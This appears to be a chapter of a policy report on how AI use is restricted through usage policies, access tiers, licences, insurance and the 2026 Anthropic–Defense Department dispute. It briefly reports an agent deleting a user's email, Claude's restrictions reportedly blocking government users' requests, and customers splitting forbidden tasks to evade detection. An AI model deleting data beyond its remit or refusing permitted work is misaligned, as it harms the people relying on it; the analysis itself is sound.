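| Product | Who can restrict use quickly | Who has the logs | Duty to report failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo robotaxi | Waymo | Waymo | Yes, for safety defects |
| Privately owned Tesla | Tesla, by remote update | The car and Tesla | Yes, for safety defects |
| Language model on its developer's servers | The developer | Usually the developer | Mostly for serious incidents, in some places |
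| Agent on a user's own computer, such as OpenClaw | The user | Mainly the user | Generally none |
| Downloaded open-weight model | Whoever runs it | Whoever runs it | Generally none |

The developer of a hosted model can change it for every customer on the same day, much as Waymo changed its maps. But the developer may not know whether a customer is using the model to draft birthday messages or to assess benefit claims, so it can't easily tell which uses to restrict. A robotaxi's location and road type are much easier to check than the purpose of a conversation.

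Limits are even harder to enforce on software that runs on other people's computers. OpenClaw's developers could publish a safer version after Summer Yue's agent deleted her email, but they could not make every user install it. The developer of an open-weight model cannot withdraw copies that people have already downloaded, and probably will not find out if a hospital uses the model on patients it was never tested on.

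The hospital can supply some of the missing features itself. It can run the model on a central server instead of on each doctor's computer, keep logs, and give a named person the power to stop a particular use of the model in every department at once. That would put it in a position similar to Waymo's with its fleet. But if the model fails on a particular group of patients, there may be no rule requiring the hospital to tell others who use the same model.

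## Restrictions set by contracts, licences and usage policies

For most uses of a general-purpose model, no regulator has set a permitted domain, so the first limits usually come from the supplier. The supplier's usage policy, which customers accept as part of their contract, forbids some uses and sets conditions on others. A supplier can change these terms within weeks, and a large customer can try to negotiate different ones. In 2026 the US Defense Department demanded that Anthropic drop two limits, and the dispute reached two courts.

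### What usage policies require

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to everyone who uses its model Claude, including people who reach it through a cloud provider or another company's product. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026. It bans some uses outright, such as designing weapons, running targeting software and tracking people without their consent.

The policy allows other uses on conditions. It lists 11 areas, including medicine, credit, hiring and public benefits, in which Claude's advice or decisions could seriously affect an individual. In these areas, a qualified person with the authority to change Claude's recommendations must "meaningfully review" each one before anyone relies on it, and the individual must be told that AI was involved.

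A supplier's usage policy can permit less than the government does. Suppose a company built a prescription service on Claude and followed the phases of Utah's pilot. The first phase would comply with the policy because physicians approve every renewal in advance, but the second would probably breach it because physicians would review renewals only afterwards.

The policy also sets conditions for equipment that acts on Claude's output without human approval and could hurt someone. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection to Claude. Limits on things like speed and force must come from "the equipment or a controller independent of model output". The delivery robot with a separate braking controller would meet the last condition. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) lists controls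 on autonomous physical actions among the changes.

Some favourable decisions, such as paying an insurance claim in full, need no review. This is sensible because a wrong refusal usually hurts the applicant more than a wrong payment hurts the insurer. The exemption for internal summaries and analysis is harder to apply, because if a caseworker follows the model's summary every time, the model is in effect making the decision.

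Other developers have similar rules. OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, forbade automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas "without human review". Google's December 2024 policy required human supervision of automated decisions that could materially harm people's rights in areas such as employment and healthcare.

These terms restrict what a model may be used for, but contain little about where it works well. Anthropic requires the same review whether Claude is right 99% of the time or 60%, and its policy does not require customers to test the model on their own cases. The policy also relies heavily on reviewers, although reviewers in Anthropic's own trial missed most dangerous commands. Tidying an inbox like Summer Yue's is not on the policy's list of high-risk uses. The policy makes users responsible for what their agents do.

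A usage policy can also change the permitted domain without any new evidence about the model. Anthropic's 2025 update applied the high-risk requirements only to output that reaches consumers and exempted dealings between businesses. The new version has no such general exemption. A firm that used Claude to prepare credit assessments for banks might have been exempt in October 2026 and covered in late November, even though the model and its test results were the same.

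### Access tiers and suspension

Suppliers can also give different customers different access. Anthropic's software blocks some requests about cybersecurity and biology, but professionals can apply to verification programmes to have these blocks adjusted. In June 2026 the company released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a restricted group. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards in some areas.

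Access tiers mainly address deliberate misuse. Verifying who customers are and what they intend to do doesn't show whether the model will do it well, so a verified biologist can still rely on a wrong answer about an unfamiliar organism.

If customers break the rules, Anthropic may warn them, slow or limit their access, or suspend or close their account. Suspension can also cut off users who followed the rules. If 40 clinics use one company's software and its model supplier suspends that company, all 40 lose the service. A clinic that depends on a hosted model therefore needs a fallback for losing access as well as for wrong answers.

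AI suppliers do not expect their own safeguards to catch every problem. In its advice to businesses, Anthropic says its safety features are "not failsafe" and calls its commercial partners "a second line of defense".

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department

Anthropic's policy lets it agree different restrictions with a government customer if it judges the safeguards adequate. It signed a $200 million contract with the Defense Department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The department used Claude for work such as intelligence analysis and operational planning.

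Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but kept two limits, on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes both phrases from the later court opinion. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. The department holds that the law limits what the military may do and that contractors should not add limits of their own.

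| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic until 27 February to accept the new term |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally determines that Claude is a supply chain risk |
| 6 March | The department orders its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days |
| 27 August | A federal judge in San Francisco strikes down one of two designations |
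| 25 September | A federal appeals court in Washington upholds the other by 2 votes to 1 |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

Before the refusal, the department had threatened to stop using Claude, to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, and to use the Defense Production Act to force it to remove the limits. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive called the last two threats contradictory, because one implied that Claude was a danger and the other that it was essential.

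President Trump ordered the whole federal government to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

The department had planned to remove Claude by the end of August, but this took longer because Claude was built into several systems, including a data platform run by the software company Palantir. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), citing a BBC story, reports that by early October the department had stopped using Anthropic's products and turned to OpenAI and Google.

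### The reliability argument and the moral one

Amodei gave different kinds of reason for the two limits. His main reason for the limit on weapons was that today's most advanced models are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He accepted that such weapons might be critical to national defence and offered to work with the department to make the models more reliable, but the department did not accept the offer. On this reasoning, autonomous weapons fall outside the conditions for which the models have been validated, and good enough test results would remove the objection.

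Amodei called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values", an objection that no test result could resolve. A more accurate model would make the problem worse because it could assemble a fuller picture of a person's life from location records and browsing data that the government can already buy without a warrant.

The reliability argument is strong, even though Amodei's statement included no test results, because whoever wants to use a system in new conditions needs evidence that it works there. The supplier does not have to prove that it fails. To support a claim that fewer than one in 1,000 targets would be wrong, the department would need about 3,000 realistic trials without a mistake for each main kind of terrain and enemy tactic.

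Directive 3000.09 already requires realistic tests and senior approval, so the department could argue that a ban in a contract is unnecessary. But the directive allows urgent waivers, and the department can rewrite it. A flat ban, however, can prevent the tests that might justify lifting it. A better term would allow testing but forbid use until the weapon passed thresholds that both sides had set in advance.

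If the department wanted only lawful uses, it is less obvious why it needed the limits removed. Dorf on Law's *Thanks to Anthropic for Exposing the Trump/Hegseth Plans for Mass Surveillance* (2026) says that "any lawful purpose" arguably excludes both uses already, because mass surveillance is unlawful and autonomous weapons would currently do so little to protect civilians that they would probably violate international law. Amodei disagrees about surveillance, arguing that some of it is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI. The wording also affects who decides doubtful cases. Under "any lawful use", the department's lawyers would normally decide first, whereas a named exception gives the supplier a specific term to enforce.

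The department also questioned the supplier's reliability. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which media reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president in January. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that this raised "material doubts" about whether the company would disable its software. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, adds that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked.

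An unexpected refusal during an operation could be as dangerous as a wrong answer, but the department could measure this risk by running planned tasks in advance and counting the refusals. A contract could address the separate risk of a deliberate shutdown with a notice period and a guaranteed handover. Amodei had offered to keep Claude available during a transition.

### What the courts decided

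The two courts reached different results partly because they applied different laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the department had designated Anthropic in retaliation for the company's public criticism and not because of a credible threat, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. Lin also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. Under the ruling, the department could still stop using Claude and choose another supplier, as Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026) explains.

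The appeals court in Washington considered a broader law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. The majority held that good intentions make no difference, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

Anthropic argued that it had no remote "kill switch". The judges replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the department cannot keep using old versions forever. They also rejected the claim of retaliation, finding that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. They wrote that balancing the competing risks was up to the president and the secretary.

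Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Because the law lists "manipulate" beside words such as "sabotage", she read "manipulate" as covering only subversive and deceptive acts. A contractor that openly enforces an agreed restriction is not deceiving anyone. Henderson also warned that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. That could weaken safety, because a supplier that expects to be punished for naming an unsafe use has a reason to keep quiet about it.

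Neither ruling settled whether current models are reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Anthropic argues in its petition for a rehearing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Former CIA director Leon Panetta is among those supporting the request. Morse predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The designation under the 2018 law remains in place for now.

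### Who should set the limit

The best argument for letting the supplier set limits is that it knows the model. It has run the most tests, and it hears about failures from thousands of customers, so it can notice a pattern before any one of them could. It can also refuse a use before anyone gets hurt. But nobody elected it, its commercial interests may influence where it draws the line, and it often does not disclose the test results others would need to check its judgement. Many people who agree with Anthropic's two limits would object if a different company used the same power to block a military operation it disliked.

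The user knows the setting, including what happens if the system is wrong and what the alternative is. A rule that a qualified person must review all medical advice may suit a city hospital but lead to deaths in a remote clinic that has no doctor for days. However, users often want the system to work, and other people may bear the harm if it doesn't. An army unit knows its battlefield far better than a software company does, but the civilians there have no say in whether the unit uses the system.

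A government can hold every supplier to the same limits, so a careful company does not lose business to a less careful one. It also answers to voters and courts, which makes it the best judge of moral questions such as how much surveillance to allow, although voters can hardly judge uses that are classified. In this dispute, though, the department was also the customer, and it claimed the authority to decide which limits on its own use of the product were acceptable.

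These arguments mostly concern different questions. A supplier should be free to state what it has tested and to refuse to sell its model for anything else. The user should have to show that the model works in their own setting. Legislation should settle whether a use is wrong even when the technology works, and it applies to government departments too. A department that dislikes a supplier's terms doesn't have to keep buying from it, but it can end the contract without imposing a wider ban.

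### Why the limits are hard to enforce

A supplier often cannot see how customers use its model. In June 2026 a Bloomberg interviewer asked Amodei about a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which Amnesty International attributes to the United States. Amodei said Anthropic did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with the strike, and that such use would not have violated the company's limits.

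Users often get access to a model through other companies. The department used Claude partly through Palantir's platform, and many businesses buy access from cloud providers. The supplier's policy may apply to everyone in the chain, but the last company may be the only one that knows its customer is ranking job applicants. A customer can also split a forbidden task into parts that look harmless. One request might sort addresses, another might match them to phone numbers, and the customer's own software could combine the results into a tracking system.

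Automated detection helps, but when forbidden uses are rare, most alarms can be false. Suppose a supplier handles a million sessions a day, of which 100 break its rules. A detector that catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 1% of other sessions would produce 90 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Staff could not investigate them all, and suspending every flagged account would punish mostly innocent customers.

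Review by a qualified person is the most important condition for high-stakes uses and the hardest for a supplier to check. The review happens after the model's recommendation has left the supplier's servers, so the supplier's logs look the same whether a doctor spent ten minutes on it or approved it at once. A supplier could ask large customers for evidence, such as how often reviewers change a recommendation and how many planted errors they catch.

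### Licences for open-weight models

A developer cannot monitor, suspend or recall downloaded copies of an open-weight model, so the licence is almost the only control left. Some licences restrict how the model may be used. The licence for BLOOM, an open model released in 2022, forbids using it to give medical advice or interpret medical results, and requires anyone who passes the model on to impose the same restrictions.

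Daniel McDuff and colleagues estimated that about 40,000 software and model repositories had adopted such licences by the end of 2023, but the evidence on compliance is discouraging. In 2025 James Jewitt and colleagues traced licences from models on Hugging Face to the software projects that used them on GitHub. In 35.5% of cases, the project had dropped the restrictive terms and offered its software under a permissive licence.

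That figure measures missing licence terms, not harmful uses, and many of these projects may do nothing the original licence forbade. But later users are unlikely to follow restrictions they have never seen.

One known violation shows how little a developer can do to enforce its licence. Meta's Llama licence banned military use, but Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers with military links had used an early Llama model to build a military tool. Meta called the use unauthorised but had no way to withdraw the model.

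Competition also works against restrictions, because a developer that keeps them may lose users to one that drops them. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 under a licence that banned military use, among other things. A month later it released R1 under the MIT licence, which has no restrictions on use.

Behavioural licences can still influence organisations with lawyers and a reputation to protect. A hospital that reads BLOOM's terms will probably not use it for diagnosis. The terms are much less effective against people who intend harm. They also cannot replace testing, because a licence that permits a use is not evidence that the model performs well in that use.

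### Insurance

Insurers can ask deployers for evidence before agreeing to pay for losses, which gives them a check that suppliers usually lack. Many businesses could once assume that ordinary liability insurance covered damage caused by AI because their policies did not mention it, but that assumption is becoming less safe. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance. The insurer W. R. Berkley had drafted a much broader exclusion, for some kinds of policy, that applies to any actual or alleged use of AI.

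Insurers worry particularly about failures that happen together. A faulty update to one model could lead to claims from thousands of businesses at once, whereas a thousand human clerks rarely make the same mistake on the same day. An exclusion makes the deployer pay for its own mistakes. This gives the deployer a reason to test if it reads the policy before a loss, though the exclusion does not make any system safer by itself.

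Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. The reinsurer Munich Re has offered guarantees of AI performance since 2018. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla launched insurance, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, that can pay out if a system performs much worse than it did when Armilla assessed it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, founded in the United States, combines insurance for AI agents with a safety standard and independent audits.

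Companies with good evidence could pay less for this kind of cover. Suppose a company makes 10,000 automated decisions a year, and each wrong one costs it €500. If local tests support an error rate of 1%, the expected annual loss is €50,000. Without tests, a cautious insurer might assume 5% and expect to pay €250,000. If the insurer passed on at least a quarter of the €200,000 difference through a lower premium, a €40,000 test would pay for itself in the first year.

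To price insurance for an autonomous AI system, the insurer needs to know which conditions the tests covered and which the customer will meet. If a clinic insures a diagnostic tool for use on adults and then uses it on children, the insurer may refuse to pay. The policy therefore becomes another written definition of permitted use, and the insurer has a financial reason to keep it close to the conditions in which the system was validated.

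It is hard to tell yet how much difference this insurance makes. The evidence of uptake is mostly announcements by companies that sell or buy the cover, and insurers have few past claims on which to base prices. Insurance also pays only for losses that someone can claim in money, which excludes much of the harm from surveillance. Even a genuine policy may protect patients less than it seems to, as Doctronic's original terms of service in Utah showed, so a customer can't tell what the insurance is worth without also reading the provider's terms of service.
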